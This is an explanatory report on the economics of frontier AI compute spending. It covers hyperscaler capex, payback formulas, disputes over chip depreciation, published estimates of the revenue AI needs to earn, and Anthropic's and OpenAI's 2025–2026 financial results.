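# Returns on frontier AI compute spending: transformative gains or ordinary revenue growth

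## What is the money being spent on, and what would count as a return?

Companies train and run modern AI systems on specialized chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centers. The industry calls the resulting computing capacity "compute". Spending on it rose sharply in 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became widely used. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), expected worldwide capital expenditure on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of the world's annual output. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, here mainly chips, data centers and power equipment.

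Spending on frontier AI compute could produce two kinds of return. A product return is profit from selling AI products and services. A capability return is the gain from AI that becomes able to do AI research, and later much other work, with little human labor. Knowing who pays whom helps in judging whether the spending is producing either return, because the headline totals combine several kinds of money.

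### From the chipmaker to the customer

The chain starts with the companies that design AI chips. Nvidia is the largest, and Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that its chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centers. Epoch AI calculated that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

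The AI developers, which train the most advanced models, come next. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from hyperscalers, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use chips that their parent companies own. The final customers are the people and businesses that pay for a chatbot subscription or a coding tool.

Chips are the biggest expense. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion. Computing equipment makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a typical campus, and the rest goes to real estate and power infrastructure.

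Here is the chain with invented round numbers, for one batch of servers in its first year:

| Who pays | For what | Amount | How the payer records it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaker | Memory chips from a supplier | $20 million | Cost of goods sold |
| Hyperscaler | Finished servers from the chipmaker | $100 million | Capex |
| Hyperscaler | Building and power equipment | $50 million | Capex |
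| AI developer | A year's rent of the servers | $50 million | Operating cost |
| Customers | A year's use of the AI product | $70 million | Operating cost |

The industry has only $150 million of new assets and $70 million from customers, though a headline could add up all the amounts and report $290 million of AI spending. That total counts some money more than once. The price of the servers already includes the memory, and the hyperscaler recovers its $150 million over the years through rent, which the developer pays out of its customer revenue. A measure of investment should therefore count each asset once, when its owner buys it, and a measure of the product return should start from what the final customer pays.

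The rent is also a poor guide to demand. Suppose customers paid the developer only $30 million. The developer could cover the other $20 million of rent with money raised from investors, and the hyperscaler would still report $50 million of AI revenue.

Published totals have the same problem. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a Morgan Stanley count of roughly $3 trillion in future obligations across five hyperscalers and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. If Microsoft orders servers from Nvidia and Nvidia orders memory to build them, the total can include both contracts. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this when counting chips by listing each one under the company that owns or operates it and not again under the tenant.

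Real chains are more complicated than the table shows. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a growing separation between the users of compute and the owners of the assets, with infrastructure funds, private lenders and specialist developers now providing part of the money. AI developers also rent from one another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent one data center and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year according to Epoch AI.

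### What the chips do

An AI developer uses compute in three main ways. It first runs research experiments, training many smaller or partial models to find out which methods work and discarding most of them. It then does a final training run to produce the model it will release. Research compute covers both the experiments and the training runs. The third use is inference, which means running a finished model each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task.

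Inference brings in revenue when customers use the model. When the developer's own engineers use it to write code or plan experiments, inference is an input to research, and nobody outside pays for it. A capability return would start with this internal use, so a figure for total inference cannot by itself separate capability returns from revenue.

A large share of AI chips is not used to develop or run frontier developers' models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Some of the rest runs smaller companies' models, and some runs recommender systems, the software that picks which posts and advertisements a person sees. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its AI chips about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025. A chip that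 improves ad targeting on Instagram can repay its cost through Meta's existing business, whatever happens to chatbots or automated research.

### Capex, operating costs and commitments

A hyperscaler that buys $100 million of servers pays the cash at once but spreads the cost over the servers' expected life as depreciation. If that life is five years, the charge against profit is $20 million a year. Shipp and Beale (2026) point out in *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* that chips have shorter lives than buildings, so their cost reduces profits sooner. A company can therefore report high profits in the middle of a building boom, when most of the cost has not yet been deducted.

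Operating costs, such as electricity, salaries and rent, reduce profit in the year they occur. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute is an operating cost. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These sums are mostly rent on machines that already appear in some other company's capex, so adding them to the hyperscalers' totals would count the same machines twice, the same mistake as adding up the table.

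A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. Until the chips arrive or the lease begins, the obligation usually stays off the balance sheet, the list of what a company owns and owes. Axios notes that the parties could in theory renegotiate. Advisor Perspectives (2026) is more doubtful that hyperscalers could stop spending if demand fell short, because they have signed long contracts for memory, buildings and power.

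### How large the spending is

The four largest spenders plan capex of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

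These figures are company-wide, so Amazon's includes warehouses for its retail business. Shipp and Beale estimate that 60–75% of what Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) spent in 2025 went to AI compute and data centers. If the same share held for all four companies in 2026, around $445–555 billion of the $740 billion would go to AI. The share is probably higher by now, since AI is driving most of the growth in spending.

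Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion of it is for leases that have not started, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including equipment and energy. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The lease portion is growing fast. It was $1.09 trillion for the same five companies in early August, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

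This total, too, includes items other than AI. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, lists consumer hardware from Meta's Reality Labs division and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. It adds that the count excludes existing leases and debt, and that Microsoft's purchase figures date from June.

Timing makes the commitments even easier to misread, because some orders fall due within months while some leases run for 30 years. A little under half of Meta's commitments are for leases that have yet to begin. A total of $400 billion spread evenly over 30 years would come to about $13 billion a year, less than a tenth of Meta's capex for 2026. Many of the leases are presumably shorter, so the real yearly cost will be higher, but $3 trillion in commitments clearly does not mean $3 trillion in annual spending. Adding the commitments to the capex plans would also count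 some spending twice. If a company orders chips in the summer for delivery in December, the order counts as a commitment until the chips arrive and as capex afterward, and the company's capex forecast for the year already includes it.

Other counts are also close to $3 trillion, partly by coincidence. Morgan Stanley's count covers seven companies, while a Wall Street Journal analysis quoted in FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet* covers nine. The Journal compares the nine companies' commitments with about $600 billion of capital expenditure over the preceding year.

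Epoch AI's chip estimates are a better measure than dollars of how much computing the money buys. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The 2.5-fold estimate fits the capex totals reasonably well. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so an 80% rise in spending should buy about 2.3 times as much computing.

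Growth in chip sales is different from growth in the installed stock, which builds up over years. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022 used as the common unit) by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, because installation takes months. Epoch AI's figures exclude warehouses and content licenses but include the chips that run recommender systems.

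In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips improve inference by more than their calculation speed alone would suggest. Their owners can serve more paying work with each new chip, but their older chips face stiffer competition.

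### Three outcomes

A transformative gain is a capability return large enough to raise the growth rate of the whole economy several-fold. An economy growing 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, while one growing 10% a year doubles in a little over seven. This bar is deliberately high. AI could take over a good deal of research and save developers a lot of money without raising the economy's growth rate nearly that much.

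Ordinary revenue growth is the outcome in which AI product sales repay the spending while the economy keeps growing at roughly its usual pace. "Ordinary" refers to the economy's growth, so the outcome still belongs in this category if sales grow at a rate with few precedents, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

In a shortfall, neither kind of return covers the cost of the spending. To cover it, the spending must earn back more than the original sum, since investors could have put the money elsewhere. The usual test, which Shipp and Beale apply, is whether the return on invested capital (yearly operating profit after tax as a percentage of the capital invested) exceeds the return that lenders and shareholders require. A business can fail that test while its revenue grows. In the worst of their four scenarios for a typical cloud business, revenue rises 17.8% a year from 2025 to 2030, but the return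 on invested capital drops from 16.7% to 4.7%. The revenue the industry would need is a separate calculation, which depends heavily on how long the chips last.

These outcomes overlap, especially early on. A transformative gain would eventually appear as revenue, because people would pay for what the new systems could make or do. For a while, a company heading for a transformative gain and a company that merely sells a popular coding tool could publish very similar accounts. The first company's accounts might even look worse if it used chips for research instead of renting them out or using them to serve customers.

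The outcome for a company can also differ from the outcome for the technology. In the table above, the chipmaker keeps its $100 million whether or not the hyperscaler collects enough rent. A developer could build AI that transforms the economy and still lose money if competitors offered the same capability a few months later and drove the price down to the cost of running it. Most of the gain would then go to customers. PIMCO, an investment manager, warned in 2025 that today's market leaders may not turn rapid growth into sustained earnings, and that winners and losers can change as a technology spreads. A shortfall for Oracle's shareholders, for example, would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI can automate research.

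## How much revenue would repay the spending?

A company that buys chips and data centers has to recover what it paid and give its investors a return. The revenue it needs depends on the price of each asset, the asset's economic life (the years in which it earns more than it costs to run), the return investors require, and the share of revenue left after paying for electricity, staff and all other expenses.

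### The payback formula

The calculation starts the way a mortgage does. If an asset costs C, lasts n years and must return a rate i, its owner needs this much every year:

yearly charge = C × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

The required yearly revenue equals the total charges for all the assets divided by the share of revenue that remains for capital.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion, with $60 billion going to chips that last five years and $40 billion to buildings and power equipment that last fifteen. If investors want a 10% annual return, repaying them takes $15.8 billion a year for the chips and $5.3 billion for the buildings and power equipment, or $21.1 billion in total. If half of revenue is left to cover these capital costs, the company needs about $42 billion of revenue a year. If the chips last only three years, it needs about $59 billion.

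| Economic life of the chips | Yearly charge for chips | Yearly charge for buildings and power | Revenue needed per year | Scaled to $740 billion of capex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | $34.6 billion | $5.3 billion | $80 billion | $590 billion |
| 3 years | $24.1 billion | $5.3 billion | $59 billion | $435 billion |
| 5 years | $15.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $42 billion | $310 billion |
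| 6 years | $13.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $38 billion | $280 billion |

The last column applies the same proportions to the four largest spenders' capex plans for 2026, only part of which is for AI. If that part is 60–75%, the share Shipp and Beale estimated for three of the four companies in 2025, it would need roughly $190–235 billion a year with chips that last five years, or $260–325 billion with chips that last three.

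This revenue would repay only one year of purchases. If the four companies spent $740 billion every year for five years, each year's purchases would add another $310 billion to the annual revenue they need, bringing it to about $1.56 trillion by the end.

The assumption that half of revenue remains for capital is about right for a cloud business. In Shipp and Beale's composite of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud units, operating profit was 30.8% of revenue in 2025 and depreciation was another 16.8%, which makes just under 48% before tax. But an AI developer often stands between the cloud company and the final customer, and it also has to pay for salaries and research. If only 30% of what the final customer pays reaches the owners of the chips and buildings, repaying the $100 billion outlay would take $70 billion of revenue a year instead of $42 billion.

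Developers also have to keep replacing their models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of a given quality of model output falls by about 70% a year, because new models enter the market rather than because developers cut prices on old ones. A developer that stopped training new models would soon have little to sell, so revenue has to cover the cost of training replacements before it can repay the spending on chips.

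The formula also assumes equal revenue every year, but an aging chip usually earns less each year. If the chips' earnings fell by 20% a year over a five-year life, the company in the example would need $56 billion of revenue in the first year and $29 billion in the fifth. A slow start would therefore leave a larger shortfall than the $42 billion average suggests.

### What data centers earn under contract

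Some companies that build data centers and rent them out disclose enough to check the formula against real prices. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects their figures per megawatt, the usual unit for a data center's size. IREN, one of these companies, spent $29 million per megawatt on servers for a project it is renting to Microsoft, and $14–16 million per megawatt on the data center itself. With five-year servers, a fifteen-year building and a 10% return, the formula gives a yearly charge of about $9.6 million per megawatt, close to the $9.7 million Microsoft pays.

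That leaves almost nothing for electricity and staff. IREN can accept a lower return because it borrows at about 7% for this project, which lowers the charge to about $8.7 million, and because Microsoft pays for part of the servers in advance. IREN also keeps the building when the five-year contract ends. Still, the margin is thin, and IREN's profit depends a good deal on how it can use the site afterward.

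Shorter contracts pay far better. IREN reports more than $20 million per megawatt a year on recent three-year contracts, and its competitor CoreWeave about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) costs about $50 billion to build and brings in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) likewise estimates that an AI data center pays for itself in about one year at on-demand prices, the rates for customers who make no long commitment.

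A one-year payback would settle the whole question if owners could count on it. They can't. A three-month contract at CoreWeave's rate brings in $10 million per megawatt, against a building cost of around $50 million, and then the owner has to find another tenant at whatever the price is by then. Most of the rental market doesn't work this way in any case. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an April 2026 report by a chip research firm, puts most rentals on contracts of six months or longer, with AI developers often signing for four or five years. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

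### The dispute over chip life

Hyperscalers depreciate their servers over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry has accused them of inflating their profits this way, because he thinks chips become outdated in two or three years. Spreading the cost over too many years makes the reported cost too low in each of them.

*When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026), an article for the investment firm Research Affiliates, also puts a chip's economic life at about three years. The estimate is based on the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, which fell from peaks near $8 in 2024 to below $3 by late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. Brightman multiplies the rent by the hours in a year, assumes customers use the chip 60% of the time, and subtracts depreciation, running costs and an 8% charge for capital. In the fourth year, the chip still earns more than its electricity and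 upkeep cost, so the owner leaves it running, but it no longer earns a return on its purchase price.

The sub-$1 price is the weak point. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history in which the average H100 rent stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March 2026. One-year contracts rose over the same months, from $1.50–2.05 to $2.00–2.70. Neither series ever went below $1. Brightman explains in an endnote that the sub-$1 figure comes from the open spot market, where owners sell spare hours, and that index prices were still $2–3 in December 2025. Brightman's series therefore switches from one kind of price to another at the point where the fall looks steepest.

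The difference matters because an H100 used by customers 60% of the time earns about $5,300 a year at $1 an hour and $14,700 at $2.80. SemiAnalysis sells market data and helps arrange some rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market, but other price data agree with it. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 in mid-October, and the median advertised price was $3.53.

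Used chips have held their value too. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, a July 2026 newsletter, reports that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value and that the A100, Nvidia's previous generation, had kept most of its value. Blockworks' *Friday charts* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had earlier said that A100s shipped six years before were still running at full utilization. High utilization is weaker evidence than resale prices, because a chip can run constantly and still earn too little to repay its cost. But Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted rent for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, although the mix of listings changed over the period.

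The rental record for the H100 does not support a three-year life, but it can't show whether chips bought in 2026 will stay economic as long. H100 rents recovered because of a shortage. SemiAnalysis describes a surge in demand from AI agents, just as soaring memory prices led some operators to delay or abandon new servers. Higher rents lengthen a chip's economic life, so a glut that lowered rents would shorten it again.

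Signs of a glut had appeared by late November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity, had cut its rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. A few weeks of falling prices are weak evidence of what a chip will earn over a five-year life, but new chips cost more than the H100 did and will compete with a much larger stock of chips.

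Brightman also argues, independently of the rent figures, that limited electricity can end a chip's economic life while customers are still willing to rent it. Many data centers can't get more power from the grid, so an old chip takes up power that a better chip could use. If a new chip does twice as much computing per watt, the owner of a full 50-megawatt site can double its output by replacing working chips. Brightman calculates that with a three-year life, only about $215 billion of a projected $650 billion in 2026 hyperscaler capex would add to the stock of capital, and the rest would replace obsolete equipment.

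A useful life of five years seems a fair central assumption for chips of the H100's generation, and three years a sensible pessimistic case for newer ones. High chip rents don't guarantee that the industry as a whole earns enough, because rent is a cost to developers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text developers charge for when customers use their models, fell steeply. Chip owners gained from the higher rents, but developers had less left over from each sale.

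### Cahn's $1.5 trillion

The best-known estimate of the revenue AI needs comes from David Cahn, an investor who began publishing it at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in 2023. The method has only a few steps:

1. Take Nvidia's projected data center revenue for the fourth quarter, scaled up to a full year.
2. Double it, because chips are about half the cost of a data center.
3. Double it again, so that the cloud company and the company selling the AI product can together keep a 50% margin.

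Sequoia Capital's *AI's $200B Question* started with $50 billion of Nvidia revenue, doubled it to get $100 billion of data center spending, and doubled that to get $200 billion of required revenue. The estimate of required revenue rose to $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. The latest figure implies about $375 billion of Nvidia revenue. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) checks it against forecasts of hyperscalers' data center capex for 2026, which are around $750 billion. Doubling that for the margin also gives $1.5 trillion.

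This figure is the revenue that customers must pay over the whole life of the equipment bought in one year. People often misread it as a yearly figure. Tom's Hardware, for instance, reported the 2024 version under a headline about earning $600 billion per year. Cahn adds the four estimates to get roughly $3 trillion of lifetime revenue needed from everything built since ChatGPT's launch.

Spread over five years, $1.5 trillion comes to $300 billion a year, close to the $310 billion that the payback formula gives for a similar outlay. The agreement is partly luck, because Cahn's method doesn't account for interest or chip life. Its total is $1.5 trillion whether customers pay it in three years or in ten, a difference that matters a great deal to investors. The misreading of this total as an annual figure becomes roughly true if spending stays at the 2026 level for long enough. Once each year's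 new equipment replaces equipment that no longer earns revenue, customers have to pay about $1.5 trillion every year.

Cahn expects the method to become less reliable. The estimate would be too low because Nvidia's revenue leaves out the chips that Google and others design for themselves, and because rising memory prices push up the cost of the data center around each chip.

In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, Cahn argued that better chips would soon arrive and that buyers were overestimating how well an H100 bought in 2024 would hold its value after three or four years. Just under two years later, the evidence was mixed. SemiAnalysis' average H100 rent fell from $4.77 in the second quarter of 2024 to $2.80 in March 2026, but a one-year contract cost $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, about the same as the $2.20–2.50 of two years earlier.

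### JPMorgan's $650 billion

JPMorgan's estimate looks much lower than Cahn's, though it covers far more spending. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, a 10% return on AI investment could require $650 billion of revenue a year, or about $35 a month from every iPhone user. Its article refers to "current AI investments", but the bank's November 2025 research note, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, refers to all the investment JPMorgan modeled through 2030, which is about $5 trillion. The revenue would also have to continue "into perpetuity".

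For $5 trillion of spending, the payback formula gives about $2.1 trillion a year, more than three times the $650 billion figure. Most of the gap is probably because the $650 billion is assumed to continue forever. If the assets never wore out, a 10% return on $5 trillion would be $500 billion a year, leaving $150 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. But if 60% of the money went into chips that last five years, replacing them alone would cost about $600 billion a year. The $650 billion is too low to repay the build-out unless it means revenue after most running and replacement costs.

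Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan had raised its forecast of worldwide AI capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. If the bank's earlier estimate of the revenue required rose in proportion, it would now be about $700 billion a year.

### Would only artificial general intelligence pay for the largest plans?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Cahn's *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* claimed that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. Some in the industry were then talking about building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers. Cahn wrote this after OpenAI released GPT-5, when ChatGPT was bringing in a little over $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion. Cahn thought progress in new models had tapered off and that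 leading researchers were pushing back their AGI forecasts, while companies spent as if the opposite were true.

At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion and 250 gigawatts would cost $12.5 trillion. If chips last five years, the formula gives required revenue of about $2.1 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, or roughly 2% and 5% of the world's current annual output. If chips last only three years, the required revenue would rise to $2.9 trillion and $7.3 trillion a year.

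Two percent of world output is an enormous amount of revenue for one industry, but earning it may not require AGI. The three cloud businesses that Shipp and Beale studied had combined revenue of about $278 billion in 2025, some of it unrelated to AI. Market forecasts put their growth at about 34% a year, which would bring their revenue to $1.2 trillion in 2030. Two more years at that pace would bring it past $2.1 trillion. Growth that fast for seven years would be remarkable. Even so, the 100-gigawatt plan is no longer far outside mainstream forecasts, since JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion would buy about 110 gigawatts at Huang's price.

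A reader replying to Cahn's essay offers another way to test the claim. Suppose AI agents well short of AGI raise world output by a one-time 3% and save 1% of the world's wage bill. With the reader's figures of $110 trillion for output and $55 trillion for wages, the gain is about $3.85 trillion a year. To repay the cost of 100 gigawatts, AI companies would have to collect 55% of that gain from their customers. That share would be hard to collect, because customers who give up most of the benefit have little reason to reorganize their work around AI. A somewhat larger gain would make repayment much easier and would still not require anything close to AGI.

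The 250-gigawatt plan would need $5.3 trillion a year in revenue, which is more than the reader's entire gain and nearly a tenth of all wages. To earn that much, AI would probably have to take over a large part of the world's paid work, which is close to what people mean by AGI. So Cahn's claim is plausible for 250 gigawatts, though it is too strong for 100.

Cahn's July 2026 piece is more hopeful and does not repeat the claim about AGI. Cahn attributes the year's faster capex growth to AI agents that can work through long tasks, and says AI coding offers a clearer path to earning back the spending than existed when the series began. Cahn was especially struck by Anthropic, whose run-rate revenue was rumored to have reached $60 billion. But the required revenue had risen in a year from $840 billion to $1.5 trillion.

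## Are AI products earning enough so far?

In July, Cahn had only a rumor to go on for Anthropic's revenue, but the company has since published its accounts. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. The two filings describe a business that roughly covers its running costs while growing extremely fast.

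### A profit, then a loss

Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, against $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, went the other way, from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributes the loss mainly to two items:

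- $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts.
- $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

The donation charge used no cash and was unrelated to product sales. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The cost of short-term compute matters more for the return on its products, because Anthropic needed that capacity to run its business and had to pay the going price.

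Anthropic also publishes an adjusted figure that leaves out the donations and the shares it gives employees as pay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. The adjusted profit rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. This measure is somewhat flattering because it leaves out share-based pay, which uses no cash but reduces every other shareholder's stake in the company.

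Growth also became more expensive. Anthropic's compute costs rose by about 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third. Lower prices explain a little of this. Nolan reports that contract discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%.

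### The $104 billion loss

ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the operating loss for the same period at $1.26 billion, so almost none of the net loss came from selling AI. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments account for $94.3 billion of it.

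A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion at the time, and the company's value then triples, the note is worth $3 billion. The company records a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and its recorded losses on these notes rose with it. The losses reflect a real transfer from other shareholders to the noteholders, but they would have been smaller if Anthropic's business had done worse.

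The loss has a corresponding gain in the investor's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on its Anthropic shares. An estimate of the return from AI products should exclude both the gain and the loss.

Cash flow is a better guide. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic spends little on its own equipment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its capex for the first half at $482 million, which left free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of about $3.45 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion since its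 founding.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic reports a ratio it calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. A ratio of 2 means customers paid two dollars for every dollar Anthropic spent on computing. The table combines figures from Sacra, Tully and Parekh. Some entries come from subtracting one published total from another, so they are approximate.

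| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | 0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

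Most of the improvement came in the first half of 2026. Second-quarter revenue was more than five times its level two quarters earlier, while compute costs nearly doubled.

The "compute efficiency" ratio depends partly on the price of compute. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute had cost about a third less, the third-quarter ratio would have stayed at 2.08. A price difference of that size between short and long contracts is plausible, since CoreWeave's contracts of a few months cost roughly four times as much per megawatt as Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN. So the ratio may have fallen entirely because of how Anthropic bought its compute, with no decline in revenue per chip. In that case, the ratio would recover as cheaper capacity arrives, unless Anthropic runs short of compute again.

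The ratio also combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of research. For example, two developers could each have $100 of revenue and spend $50 on compute, giving both a ratio of 2. One spends $40 serving customers and $10 on research, and the other does the reverse. After paying for the compute to serve customers, the first has $60 left and the second has $90. The second has a far more profitable product but chooses to spend more on research. Sacra likewise warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The ratio leaves out salaries and sales costs.

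### Who is paying Anthropic

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year earlier. At 100%, the group's total spending is unchanged, after counting those who left. Software companies are usually pleased with 120%. According to Rijo, Anthropic's figure was about 900% at the end of September 2026, so the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

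If that held for all of Anthropic's customers, those who were already paying in the third quarter of 2025 would account for about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion it earned a year later. Most of the growth would then have come from existing customers using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, far more heavily. That is good evidence that they find it useful, but weaker evidence that this growth will continue, because a company that has just multiplied its AI budget by nine is unlikely to do it again. Usage-based charges also make up 79% of Anthropic's revenue, so a customer can cut its bill by using Claude less.

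The revenue is spread fairly widely across customers. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the preceding year and together provided 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. No customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together provided about 25%, and their share had fallen to 21% by the third quarter.

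Few of these customers have promised to stay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed obligations with customers who can leave at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the third quarter. Business can also move quickly. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

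### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited results for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, and most of the additional $40 billion or so was the same kind of accounting charge as Anthropic's.

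OpenAI's operating loss was 1.6 times its revenue, far worse than Anthropic's 2026 results. But in the first half of 2025, Anthropic lost $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion, or about 1.8 times its revenue. A developer can evidently go from losses that large to roughly breaking even within a year if its revenue grows fast enough.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is doing so. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites an August Financial Times report that OpenAI's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion, after rising 35% in the quarter to date. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A full year of revenue at $40 billion would cover 80% of that, slightly more than the share Anthropic managed at the end of 2025, but OpenAI would still be losing money even before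 paying salaries.

### What the hyperscalers earn from AI

The hyperscalers' accounts give limited information about AI revenue because they usually include it in a larger total. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's filings included its cloud agreement with Anthropic only as part of a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, with no customer named. The size of the commitment, about $121 billion, was disclosed only in Anthropic's filing.

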